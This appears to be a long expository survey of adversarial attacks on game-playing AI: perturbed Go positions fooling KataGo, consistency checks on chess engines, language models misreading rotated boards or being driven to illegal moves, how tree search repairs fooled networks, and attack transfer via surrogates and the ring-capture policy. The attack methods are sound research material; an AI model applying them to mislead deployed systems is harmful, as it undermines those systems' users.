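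Lan and colleagues reply to this objection by giving the examiner a hint. Suppose the examiner rates the original position at 0.90 because it has found a winning move. In the altered position it overlooks that move, just as the target does, and its estimate drops to 0.30. It would then conclude that the added stones had changed the position, and the search would discard a genuine success. To prevent this, Lan and colleagues make the examiner also evaluate the position after the original best move, and they use

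$$\max\big(V(s'),\; 1 - V(s'_{+})\big),$$

where $s'_{+}$ is the altered position after that move. The 1 is there because it is now the opponent's turn. If the opponent's winning chance is 0.12, the corrected estimate is 0.88, and the two positions count as equivalent after all.

The hint corrects mistakes that would make the success rate too low. It may not correct all of them, which could be one reason why KataGo's policy looks the most robust of the four. Playing strength is also a plausible explanation, since Lan and colleagues note that the robustness ranking matches the programs' playing strength.

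The opposite mistake is more serious. The examiner might judge a stone harmless when it changes the outcome, and then count a sensible new move as a blunder. The hint can't prevent this, because it takes the higher of two estimates and so can only raise the result. It also doesn't help if the examiner misjudges the original and altered positions in the same way, as might happen when both contain the ring of stones, because the two estimates then agree and comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

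The human checks answer this part of the objection better, because amateurs can usually tell whether a stone in settled territory achieves anything, even though they can't reliably judge close positions. The objection is a good reason to doubt the exact percentages, particularly for KataGo, but not to doubt that the mistakes exist.

### Chess positions that must have the same value

The rules of chess make it possible to do without an examiner. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested programs on pairs of positions that should have the same value. If a program evaluates them very differently, it must be wrong about at least one, although the test doesn't show which. They used four checks:

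- Rotation and reflection: on a board without pawns or castling rights, all directions are alike, so turning or reflecting the board can't change the result.
- Mirroring: if White and Black exchange positions and the other player is to move, the player to move has the same prospects as before.
- Forced move: if a player has only one legal move, playing it can't change the expected result.
- Recommended move: after the program plays the move it considers best, its evaluation should stay about the same.

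The first three follow from the rules. The fourth tests whether the program agrees with itself.

They applied the checks to Leela Chess Zero, whose tree search evaluated 400 positions (nodes) before returning a result. For rotation and reflection, they generated 200,000 positions with four pieces on each side and recorded the largest difference in evaluation among the transformed versions. The other checks used 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. Evaluations run from −1 to +1, so a difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the range.

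| Check | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | Below 0.01% | 0% |

Small disagreements are common, but differences above 0.5 occurred in only about 180 of the 200,000 rotated or reflected positions and about 40 of the 400,000 with a forced move. These rates are per position, so they are not comparable with the per-game rates for Go.

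Mirroring causes the fewest failures, probably because AlphaZero-style networks receive the board from the perspective of the player to move, so a mirrored position produces almost the same input. Rotation causes the most, but the comparison is not quite fair because the rotation test gave each position several chances to fail and used positions without pawns, which are rare in the games that chess programs learn from.

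Some of the failures would lose a game. In a position from a master game, Leela recommended moving a rook to e8 and put Black's winning chance at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move let White force checkmate.

### More search, and a search for failures

With a single node, Leela's evaluation is essentially that of the network alone. In the recommended-move check, the share of positions with a difference above 0.5 was 3.2% with one node, 0.07% with 100, 0.03% with 400 and below 0.01% with 3,200. Most of the improvement comes early, and the eightfold increase from 400 nodes to 3,200 reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

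The single-node figures can also be roughly compared with those for Go. A difference of 1.0 on Leela's scale equals 0.5 on the scale of Lan and colleagues, their lower threshold. With one node, 0.5% of chess positions failed the recommended-move check by more than 1.0 on Leela's scale. If a game has 80 positions, each with an independent 0.5% chance of such a failure, about a third of games will contain at least one, without anyone altering positions or searching for weaknesses.

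Fluri and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm to search for them. It starts with 1,000 random positions without pawns and keeps those whose evaluation changes most when the board is rotated 180 degrees. It combines these by swapping pieces between boards, makes small random changes, such as moving a piece to a neighbouring square, and repeats the process for up to 20 generations.

With 1,600 nodes per evaluation, random sampling of 50,000 positions found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of them. The genetic search found such differences in 0.09%. The ninefold ratio is imprecise because it compares about 45 positions with 5, and two repeat runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%. The genetic search found fewer small differences than random sampling, presumably because it concentrates on the worst cases. The genetic search uses only Leela's evaluations. Leela's weights are public, so an attacker could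 use gradients to choose the changes, but Fluri and colleagues didn't try this.

They also tested two versions of Stockfish, one with a small neural network and one with a hand-written evaluation. Both failed all four checks on some positions. Differences above 0.5 occurred in 0.8% to 1.8% of positions for the neural-network version and 0.2% to 0.4% for the hand-written version. Stockfish reaches the ends of the scale more readily than Leela does, which inflates these figures. But the hand-written version fails without a neural network, so the failures are not necessarily adversarial examples of the kind found in image classifiers.

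Many of Stockfish's inconsistent evaluations may come from its search. An earlier study found inconsistencies when Stockfish searched only ten half-moves ahead. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the study in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), using deeper searches and positions from real games, and found Stockfish much more consistent. For any given position, they found a depth beyond which the differences disappear.

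They traced most of the differences to the order in which Stockfish examines moves. Turning the board changes that order, which can change the result of a search that stops early. They regard this as normal for a chess engine, not a fault. Some of Leela's differences at 400 nodes may have a similar cause, but its failures with a single node can't, because it does almost no searching at that setting.

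### Language models and illegal moves

Language models given chess positions as text fail symmetry tests far more often. In late 2025, Hu and colleagues tested six commercial models on 500 positions without pawns and on the same positions rotated 180 degrees. They counted a pair as consistent if the two evaluations were within 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight. The best model, Grok 4.1 Fast, was consistent on 10.6% of pairs, and the worst, DeepSeek Chat, on 1.6%.

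The models often misread the board before evaluating it. They declined to evaluate 1,367 of the rotated positions, but declined only 355 times for the same positions before rotation. The reason given for declining a rotated position was nearly always that it was illegal. In 818 cases the output stated that one side had more than one king, which was never true.

Rotation reverses the order of the ranks in the text, so White's pieces tend to appear where Black's usually do. Reflecting the board from left to right, which keeps the ranks in order, caused fewer inconsistencies. DeepSeek Chat, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Turbo were each consistent on 71% to 76% of the pairs of original and reflected positions.

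In 223 of the rotated pairs, the original position still had castling rights, so the two positions were not exactly equivalent. Hu and colleagues used Stockfish to confirm that each pair had nearly the same value, so their test still depended on an outside evaluator. The failures are too frequent for the inexact pairs to explain them. But misreading an unfamiliar text is a different problem from misjudging a board, so these results are weak evidence about networks that take input planes.

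An attacker can avoid the question of harmlessness by looking for a mistake that the rules alone can identify, so that no stronger program has to judge the position. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* does this with 24 small language models trained on lists of chess moves. The attacker plays White, makes only legal moves, and succeeds if the model replies with an illegal move or indicates that the game is over when it isn't.

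The most successful attack tries every legal move and picks the one after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. It needs those probabilities but no gradients, and it beat the attack based on a probe of the model's internal board. Against a model trained on ten million random games, it succeeded 97% of the time, but illegal moves accounted for only 45 of those percentage points and false endings for the rest. AlphaZero-style programs can't make either mistake, because the surrounding software removes illegal moves and decides when the game is over.

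The models trained on the most human games were harder to attack. One of them had learned from 16 million games from the website Lichess, and 99.85% of its moves were legal in ordinary games. The attack succeeded in just under 40% of games that started from openings in its training data. The success rate rose to 67% when each side first made 10 random legal moves, and to 86% when each made 30. Much of the model's apparent robustness came from playing games similar to those it had trained on.

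## Whether looking ahead repairs a fooled network

Strong Go and chess programs usually check their network's first choice by tree search before playing it. An attack that fools the network may therefore fail against the whole program. Fluri and colleagues found far fewer large inconsistencies in Leela's evaluations when it searched more positions. But the network also guides the search, so a fooled network can steer the search away from the move that would expose the mistake.

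### How the search picks the next move to try

In each simulation, an AlphaZero-style program follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)} .$$

$Q$ is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move (its prior), $N$ is the number of simulations that have followed it, and $c$ is a constant. This rule is PUCT, which *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) describes as the current standard, used in every program from AlphaGo to MuZero. The second term is an exploration bonus that grows slowly during the search and drops each time a simulation follows the move.

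Suppose $c$ is 1.5 and the search has run 50 simulations, so the square root is 7.07. An untried move with a prior of 0.6 would have a bonus of 1.5 × 0.6 × 7.07, or about 6.4. Values only range from −1 to +1, so no difference in value could outweigh that bonus, and a real search tries the move almost immediately. If all 50 simulations go to that move, its bonus falls to 0.12. An untried move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of about 0.01, so the search may never try it.

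Whether it does depends on the value that the program assumes for untried moves. In the version of AlphaZero described by Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, they start at 0. If the favourite turns out to lose, its average drops below 0 and the untried moves become attractive at once. KataGo starts them up to 0.2 below the average value of the current position, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. When one bad move has taken nearly all the simulations, that average is bad too, so the untried moves stay about 0.2 behind. Ignoring the favourite's own small bonus, a move with a gap of $d$ to make up gets its first simulation after about

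$$N \approx \left(\frac{d}{c\,P}\right)^2$$

simulations. With a gap of 0.2 and $c = 1.5$, a prior of 0.001 means a wait of about 18,000 simulations, while a prior of 0.01 means a few hundred. To get even one of the first 50, a move needs a prior of about 2%.

To fool the search, an attacker has to do more than change the network's first choice. If a perturbation cuts the best move's probability from 0.55 to 0.33 and another move overtakes it, the search will still try both within a few simulations. The attacker has to push the good move's prior probability down to a percent or less. Lan and colleagues say KataGo overlooks the capture at E1 in their example because the altered position gives that move such a low prior that 50 simulations don't reveal how good it is.

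*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) describes the older UCT rule alongside PUCT. UCT has no prior. Its bonus is $C\sqrt{\log N(s)/N(s,a)}$, which is infinite for an untried move, so the search tries every move once before repeating any. An attack therefore couldn't hide a move from a long enough search, but positions in Lan and colleagues' games have about 150 legal moves on average, and 50 simulations would cover only a third of them. Short searches are strong because they rely on the prior, so an attack that distorts the prior can easily mislead them.

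Some programs reduce this reliance on the prior. During training, KataGo replaces a quarter of the prior at the current position with random noise to help it discover unexpected moves, but it leaves the noise out of searches meant to be as strong as possible. The program in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) raises $c$ from 2.5 at the start of a search to about 6.4 after a million simulations, so long searches also look at more moves with a low prior.

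### When the attack changes the position

If the attacker adds a stone or moves a piece, the search starts from the real new position and follows the rules from there. When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the program uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate.

Looking ahead can expose even an extreme error. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attacker that makes only legal moves and tricks KataGo into passing at the wrong time. The attacker then passes too, which ends the game with KataGo behind. Without search, KataGo won only 1.2% of these games, although its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5% after its last move. A short search finds the defeat because it is only two passes away. The attacker still won up to 88% of games when KataGo used 8 simulations per move, but only 8% at 16, and it could no longer exploit KataGo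 at 32 or more.

Search can also keep a value network's errors from affecting play. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe and compared its value network with the true result of every legal position. The program played perfectly with search, but the network rated some winning positions as losses, mostly ones that were rare or absent in training. For Connect Four, they had a trained program play its least likely move on every turn of 100,000 games against itself. They found 52,768 different endgame positions with large value errors. The average squared error was 2.36, where 4 would mean complete confidence in the wrong winner. An attack could cause errors this large without making the program lose, if the search can reach the end of the game from the attacked position.

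In the middle of a Go game, the end is too far away for the search to reach, so it relies on the network's estimates of later positions. The added stones are still on the board in those positions, so the network may misjudge them too. Errors caused by the order of moves should fade sooner, because KataGo's input marks only the last five moves and the added stones drop out of that record after five more.

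### When the attack changes only the input

An off-board perturbation changes the network's input but not the game itself. What search can repair therefore depends on where the attacker can alter that input.

If the attacker alters only the input for the current position, the search starts with the wrong priors for its first move, but the network evaluates every later position correctly. The search may not try a good move for thousands of simulations, as in the example above, but once it does, the value it gets for that move is sound. A false value estimate for the current position does little harm, because it doesn't favour one move over another.

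If the attacker alters the input for every position in the search, the values are wrong throughout the tree, and further simulations only add more wrong values. Even so, one fixed perturbation may have little effect if it shifts every estimate equally. An equal shift does not change the order of moves at the same depth. It also partly cancels between depths, because AlphaZero's network evaluates each position from the point of view of the player to move. Adding 0.2 to every estimate therefore helps the attacked player at half the levels of the tree and the opponent at the other half.

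Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo Zero rotates or reflects each position at random before the network evaluates it. This is another obstacle to an attack, because a perturbation added beforehand would have to work in all eight orientations. AlphaZero dropped the random rotations and reflections because chess and shogi lack Go's symmetries.

An attacker with access to the program's memory could compute a new perturbation for each position. The attacker would have to get the gradient from the network, because the program chooses its move by visit counts, which have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The same is true of a Q-network's choice of action.

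MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, is more exposed because it doesn't use the rules of the game in its search. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) describes its three networks. One turns the observed board or screen into a hidden state (a set of numbers), another predicts the hidden state after each possible move, and the last produces move probabilities and a value. The search uses the real observation only once, at the start, so if an attacker alters it, every position the program predicts is based on the altered version.

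Guei and colleagues tested how well MuZero handles its own errors, though not attacks, in 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. They trained a decoder to turn the hidden states back into pictures. The imagined positions became less accurate as the program looked further ahead, especially in the Atari games. Search corrected enough of these errors for MuZero to play well, although very large search trees could weaken its play. The pictures were also worse for unfamiliar situations, and in Pong the ball could disappear. A tampered frame is likely to be unfamiliar too, so search may repair less of the damage in MuZero than in AlphaZero.

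Nobody appears to have measured the effect of either kind of tampering on a program that searches. *WMAttack* alters only the frames, not the game, but its target, DreamerV3, takes actions directly from its policy without a tree search.

### KataGo with 1 to 50 simulations

Lan and colleagues measured what happens when the position changes by repeating their attack on KataGo with different amounts of search. They used 19 of AlphaGo Zero's self-play games and the lower threshold of 0.5. With one simulation, KataGo simply follows its network.

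| Simulations | Value, one stone | Value, two stones | Policy, one stone | Policy, two stones | Positions tried per game (policy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% | 18,347 |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 3,309 |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 6,666 |
| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% | 12,466 |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% | 89,512 |

With up to 25 simulations, the two-stone policy attack still made KataGo play a losing move in every game. At 50 simulations, it succeeded in 13 of the 19 games, and the one-stone version succeeded in only four. The paper's abstract says KataGo plays a losing move in 58% of games at 50 simulations, but the table lists that figure for the value attack.

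A very short search made the one-stone policy attack easier. The attack succeeded in 16 of 19 games against the network alone and in all 19 against a search of five simulations. The three-game difference could be chance, but the attack also needed less than a fifth as many positions to succeed against the search. A likely reason is that five simulations add only a few value estimates to the prior, and one bad estimate can make the program abandon a good first choice with too few simulations left to correct the error.

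Search also increases the computation the attack needs. Counting the examiner's 800 simulations per position, the policy attack took about 0.7 million network evaluations per game against the network alone and 38 million against the network searching with 50 simulations.

The remaining mistakes are harder to see, because a program that looks ahead tends to avoid obvious blunders. Lan and colleagues' amateur players could confirm only 70% of the losing moves that the program chose with search. If that proportion held for the 13 games at 50 simulations, a person could confirm the mistake in about nine of them.

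### What 50 simulations can and cannot show

Lan and colleagues justify stopping at 50 simulations by saying that the best programs are already superhuman at that point. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* suggests that this slightly overstates their strength. It estimates a KataGo network's Elo rating at about 2,740 without search, 3,060 with 8 simulations and 4,500 with 512, compared with 3,845 for the best human player. The rating rises fairly steadily with each doubling of simulations, so 50 simulations would give about 3,700, close to the best human players but not beyond them. Lan and colleagues' results therefore show that a very strong player can make these mistakes.

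These results can't show that a program with a much longer search makes the same mistakes, because the examiner was KataGo with 800 simulations. An attack counted as a success only if the examiner judged the altered position correctly. A search of 800 simulations would therefore probably have avoided every mistake in the table, except where the examiner needed its hint. A test of longer searches would need a stronger examiner, or a person to judge each position.

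Programs in serious play use far more than 800 simulations. In its chess matches, AlphaZero had one minute per move and searched 80,000 positions per second, or 4.8 million per move. Lan and colleagues give one example of a successful attack at 100 simulations, but they report no success rate for searches of more than 50. The success rate drops steeply between 25 and 50 simulations, which suggests that a few thousand simulations would stop most attacks with one or two harmless stones, though this extrapolates from 19 games.

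*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* also objects that the altered positions are unrealistic. In the two-stone attack, one of the added stones belongs to KataGo, so the move history implies that KataGo has just wasted a turn. An attacker who could force such a move could also force KataGo to resign. This objection applies to the attack as a way of winning games, but less to using the positions as a test, since people can play sensibly from a position however it arose.

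### Positions that survive a longer search

The same paper's other attacker provides better evidence about long searches. It captures a ring of KataGo's stones and still wins most games when KataGo uses 10 million simulations per move. Win rates don't show whether search improves KataGo's judgement, because a longer search might only make KataGo less likely to form a ring. The researchers therefore took fixed positions from games that KataGo had lost while using 1,600 simulations. A Go expert identified the last point at which KataGo could still have won, and the researchers reran the search with more simulations. In six of the positions, the capture was only three moves away.

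| Simulations | Correct move found, ten selected positions | Correct move found, six positions with a three-move trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The last of the three-move traps still fooled KataGo at 1 million simulations but not at 2.5 million. Three moves is a short distance for a Go program to look ahead, yet such traps take 50,000 simulations or more to detect. This is consistent with how PUCT delays searching moves with tiny priors, but the network's false confidence in the ring probably contributes too.

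The researchers then gave KataGo a billion simulations per move in five positions from games it had lost with a million. It chose a losing move in all five. These positions are not typical, since KataGo had already failed in each of them with a long search, but they show that no practical amount of search makes a program safe.

A position can require a long search simply because it is hard, even if it hasn't fooled a network. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) contains computer-generated positions in which Stockfish often needs a long time to find the best line, probably because there are so many pieces and possible continuations. In a typical game lost to the ring attack, by contrast, someone who had played Go for a few months might have found the saving move.

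The attacker also adapts to the search it faces. In 25 games that it won against KataGo with 1,600 simulations, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it. In 25 games that a later version won against KataGo with 10 million simulations, the average was 8.4 moves. The later version had trained against longer searches and had probably learned to favour traps that take more moves to complete.

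## How often an attack on one network fools another

Most of the attacks described so far required access to the target network, either to its weights or to its outputs on thousands of trial inputs. An attacker without that access has to develop the attack on another network, called a surrogate. The chance of success depends on how much the two networks have in common. They may share the same training data, or little more than the rules of Go. Published transfer figures also measure different things, such as changed actions, lost points and lost games, so 70% in one experiment can't be compared directly with 6% in another.

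### Two networks trained on the same experience

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, tested two very similar networks. They trained a Q-network to play Pong from four frames of 80 × 80 pixels, then trained a second network of similar design on the same stored experience. The two still had different weights because training starts from random weights and samples examples at random.

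At regular intervals during the first network's training, 100 states were picked from the stored experience and perturbed with FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA). JSMA uses gradients to find the few pixels that most influence the output and changes only those. Each attack tried to make the network choose a random action other than its preferred one. More than 70% of the perturbations from both methods also affected the second network.

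Behzadan and Munir don't specify whether the second network must switch to the same action as the first for an attack to count. The game has three actions (up, down and stand still), so a perturbation that switches the first network from up to down might switch the second from up to standing still. The paper also doesn't compare the 70% with the effect of random changes of the same size, or report how many points the second network would have lost.

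The networks were also weak players. A full training run of about 1.5 million steps produced an agent that won only 51% of the time against a simple scripted opponent, and many of the attacked networks had trained for less time. FGSM's success rate on the first network fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 steps of training, so a partly trained network may be easier to fool than a fully trained one.

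In one experiment, an attacker used transfer to disrupt an agent while it was still learning. The attacker watched the agent's experience, trained a replica on it, used the replica to compute JSMA perturbations, and added them to the frames the agent was learning from. The agent's scores soon fell below those of an undisturbed agent, and it kept losing. This shows that transfer can help an attacker, but it doesn't provide a second transfer rate, because the perturbations also corrupted what the agent learned.

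### New starting weights, then a new algorithm

Few attackers will have the target's training data. Huang and colleagues tested surrogates that had gathered their own experience by playing the same game. Training separately makes a bigger difference for game-playing agents than for image classifiers, which can all train on the same fixed set of pictures. An agent's starting weights affect how it plays at first, and therefore which situations it learns from.

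Two black-box tests measured the target's average return under attack. In the first, the attacker knew the game, the training algorithm, its settings and the network's layers, but not the random starting weights. In the second, the attacker also didn't know the algorithm or its settings, and used a surrogate network trained with a different algorithm.

Huang and colleagues tried every pairing of their best policies. Three policies trained with the same algorithm give six pairings, since each can serve as surrogate for the other two. They had only one good A3C policy for Seaquest, so they couldn't test transfer between A3C policies on that game.

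FGSM lowered the return most when it used the target's own gradients, less when it used those of another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least when it used those of a policy trained with a different algorithm. In most games, even attacks across algorithms lowered the return significantly, especially with a larger ε. The paper plots the returns as curves and gives no transfer rate, so its results can't be compared with Behzadan and Munir's 70%.

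Attacks with an $L_1$ budget transferred best. For most combinations of game and algorithm, they did nearly as much damage when computed on a surrogate trained with a different algorithm as when computed with the target's own weights. But one of these attacks drew the fake ball in Pong, which could mislead any agent that follows the ball, so the transfer of $L_1$ attacks is weaker evidence that the networks share a hidden flaw.

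The experiments show that perturbations transfer between policies trained with different algorithms. They did not test transfer between architectures, because all of these policies had the same layers and received the same 84 × 84 frames.

### Surrogates built by imitation

An attacker who can watch the target play can also train a surrogate to copy it. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, tried this on CartPole, a control task in which the agent moves a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. CartPole's input is only a few numbers, unlike an Atari screen or a game board, but the experiment shows how transfer varies with how much play the attacker has seen.

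They recorded 5,000, 2,500 or 1,000 steps of play by three agents, trained with DQN, PPO and A2C (a close relative of A3C). An episode lasts up to 500 steps, so the smallest recording covers as few as two episodes. They trained each surrogate with deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which teaches a Q-network to predict rewards and to prefer the recorded actions.

The test had three steps:

1. At each step of an episode, apply FGSM to the surrogate with ε = 0.01.
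2. If this produces an adversarial input for the surrogate, show the same input to the original agent.
3. Count a successful transfer if the original agent's action changes.

The table gives the average number of successful transfers per 500-step episode, with the share of all steps in brackets.

| Original agent | 5,000 steps observed | 2,500 steps observed | 1,000 steps observed |
|---|---|---|---|
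| DQN | 175 (35%) | 78 (16%) | 3 (0.7%) |
| A2C | 156 (31%) | 151 (30%) | 22 (4%) |
| PPO | 174 (35%) | 113 (23%) | 75 (15%) |

A longer recording always helped, but how much it helped varied widely. Doubling it from 2,500 to 5,000 steps more than doubled the transfers to the DQN agent but made almost no difference for A2C.

The percentages are shares of all 500 steps, including those at which FGSM failed on the surrogate. A transfer rate usually counts only the steps at which the attack succeeded on the surrogate. If FGSM succeeded there at 250 steps, for example, 175 successful transfers would be a rate of 70%. Behzadan and Hsu don't report how often it succeeded on the surrogate.

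Another experiment in the paper does not test transfer, because the researchers assumed that every perturbation would produce the action the attacker wanted. Under that assumption, an attacker trained with the help of the imitated policies lowered the agents' scores by at least 477 points out of about 500 by interfering at only 6 to 11 steps per episode.

### One direction for every frame, even in another game

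The surrogates so far had at least learned the same task as the target. Korkmaz went further in 2022 and tested whether a perturbation made on an agent for one Atari game also disrupts an agent playing a different one. Games have different scoring systems, so Korkmaz converts the loss into an impact score:

$$\text{Impact} = \frac{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\text{set}}}{\text{Score}_{\max} - \text{Score}_{\min}} .$$

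$\text{Score}_{\max}$ is the agent's score without an attack, $\text{Score}_{\text{set}}$ is its score under attack, and $\text{Score}_{\min}$ is its score if it always takes the worst available action. If a Pong agent normally wins by 21 points, loses by 21 when it always takes the worst action, and ties under attack, the impact is (21 − 0) / (21 + 21), or 0.5.

Korkmaz also uses a different attack, which finds a small change to a single state from one episode that makes the agent choose another action there. The attack then scales this change to a fixed $L_2$ length and adds it to every frame of a different episode. Fooling the agent this way is much harder than with a new perturbation for each frame, because the attacker can't adapt to what is on the screen.

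The two methods for finding the perturbation are the Carlini–Wagner attack and the elastic-net attack, not FGSM or PGD. The elastic-net attack adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation on fewer pixels. Korkmaz set the perturbation's length so that random noise of the same length would do little harm. The table shows the impact, averaged over ten episodes, on agents trained with double DQN, a refinement of DQN.

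| Game attacked | Random noise | Same game, elastic-net | Same game, Carlini–Wagner | Different game, elastic-net | Different game, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.078 | 0.764 | 0.118 | 0.496 | 0.022 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.054 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 0.993 | 0.036 |
| James Bond | 0.038 | 0.612 | 0.019 | 0.910 | 0.304 |
| Pong | 0.045 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.966 |
| RoadRunner | 0.027 | 0.961 | 0.649 | 0.816 | 0.919 |
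| Time Pilot | 0.031 | 0.517 | 0.228 | 0.312 | 0.017 |

Whether perturbations transfer between games depends heavily on the attack method. In Crazy Climber, a direction taken from another game had an impact of 0.993 with the elastic-net method and 0.036 with Carlini–Wagner, less than that of random noise. Across the six games, such directions had an average impact of 0.75 with elastic-net and 0.38 with Carlini–Wagner.

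A direction from another game sometimes did more harm than one from the game itself. The clearest case is James Bond, where the elastic-net direction from another game scored 0.910 and the game's own scored 0.612. Computing a new elastic-net perturbation for every frame should be the strongest attack, but it scored only 0.098 in James Bond. The new perturbations pushed the agent towards a different wrong action each time, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. In Crazy Climber, 71% of the changed actions became the same action, and the agent got stuck where almost any other action would have freed it.

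A high impact score can therefore result from a game in which repetition hurts performance, even if the perturbation didn't change more of the agent's actions. But the random-noise scores show that the networks are not fragile to every perturbation. Something about these directions makes them harmful even to networks that were not trained on the source game.

Korkmaz also varied the target's training and architecture. In Pong, a direction computed on one version of double DQN had an impact of 1.0 on that version and on three others that lacked one or both of two common additions to the algorithm. Directions from another game scored at least 0.966 on all four. These scores are too close to the maximum to tell whether changing the architecture reduces transfer.

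### From ordinary agents to robust ones

Training an agent to resist attacks doesn't reliably protect it from perturbations made on another network. Korkmaz computed perturbations using ordinary double DQN agents and added them to the frames of agents trained with a version of SA-DQN, a defence developed by Zhang and colleagues.

| Robust agent attacked | Random noise | Perturbation from the same game | Perturbation from a different game |
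|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| Bank Heist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |

In Pong, the robust agent did as badly as if it had chosen the worst action in every state. The RoadRunner agent kept most of its score when the perturbation came from its own game, but lost over half when the perturbation came from Crazy Climber.

These figures don't necessarily contradict the high returns that robust agents keep under PGD at 1/255, because Korkmaz limits the $L_2$ length of the perturbation, so some pixels may change by more than 1/255. Robust training can work within its own budget and still leave the agent vulnerable to perturbations in some of the same directions as an ordinary agent. Korkmaz's experiments show this shared vulnerability but don't test whether robust training works within its budget.

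### An uneven pair from robot control

Transfer from network A to network B can be common even when transfer from B to A is rare. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an extreme case outside games with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright while moving forward. They used Bayesian optimisation, a search method that needs no gradients, to find small changes to the robot's physical state that would make it fall.

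A controller trained with A2C fell in 98% of the altered states that made one trained with PPO fall. The PPO controller fell in only 13% of the states that made the A2C controller fall. Random changes within the same limit made the A2C controller fall just 1.3% of the time, so it wasn't simply unable to stand.

This attack moves the robot rather than altering its sensor readings, so it is closer to moving a chess piece than to perturbing an Atari frame. Transfer between game-playing networks could be similarly lopsided, and averaging the two directions would hide that, as the 56% average does for this pair.

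### A strategy that transfers between Go programs

The best-documented transfer in board games involves an adversarial policy, which plays ordinary legal moves and does not perturb the network's input. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes this attacker, which captures a ring of KataGo's stones. Its training used games against KataGo and KataGo's network outputs, but not its gradients. Its success is measured by the share of games it wins.

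| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The same attacker, with no further training, then played two other strong programs. It won 5 of 142 games (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000 simulations per move, and 8 of 132 (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000. With so few wins, the true rates could plausibly be about 1% to 8% for ELF OpenGo and 3% to 12% for Leela Zero, so the results don't show that either program is safer.

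The attacker's win rate of a few percent against these other programs is a small fraction of its win rate against KataGo, but a normal player of its strength would win essentially no games. The attacker loses to human amateurs, and even the best professionals almost never beat these programs. It was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, and these opponents often played other moves.

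When the attack did work, the victim could lose the whole board. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists two wins over Leela Zero, by 354.5 and 367.5 points. A Go board has 361 points and White got a 6.5-point bonus in these games, so the attacker must have held the whole board at the end of both. The researchers had switched off resignation, so the games continued long after they were decided.

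### When a person carries out the attack

Go programs share the weakness more widely than the 3.5% and 6.1% rates suggest. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games, then used it without a computer's help to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. On a public Go server, the expert also won 14 of 15 games against a customised version of KataGo, and won again after giving it a nine-stone head start, an enormous advantage.

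Other people have since used the strategy to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. FineArt is closed-source, so an attacker can't study its weights, but an attack developed on an open program still worked on it. These reports don't include the number of games lost, so they show that each program has the weakness but not how often an attempt succeeds. The 14 wins out of 15 give a rate, but only against another version of KataGo.

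The trained attacker keeps playing as if it faced KataGo, whereas a person can adjust the plan when the opponent makes an unexpected move. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap between the attacker's results and the expert's.

### Between versions of one program

An attacker that beats one version of KataGo doesn't always beat another. KataGo's developers have published networks from throughout its training. The ring attacker that beat the latest of these also did well against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. Attackers trained only against that early network did poorly against both later ones. In another test, the researchers trained one attacker against the latest network and one against the quarter-way network. Each did better against the network it had trained on than against the other, so the attacker trained on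 the stronger network did worse against the weaker one.

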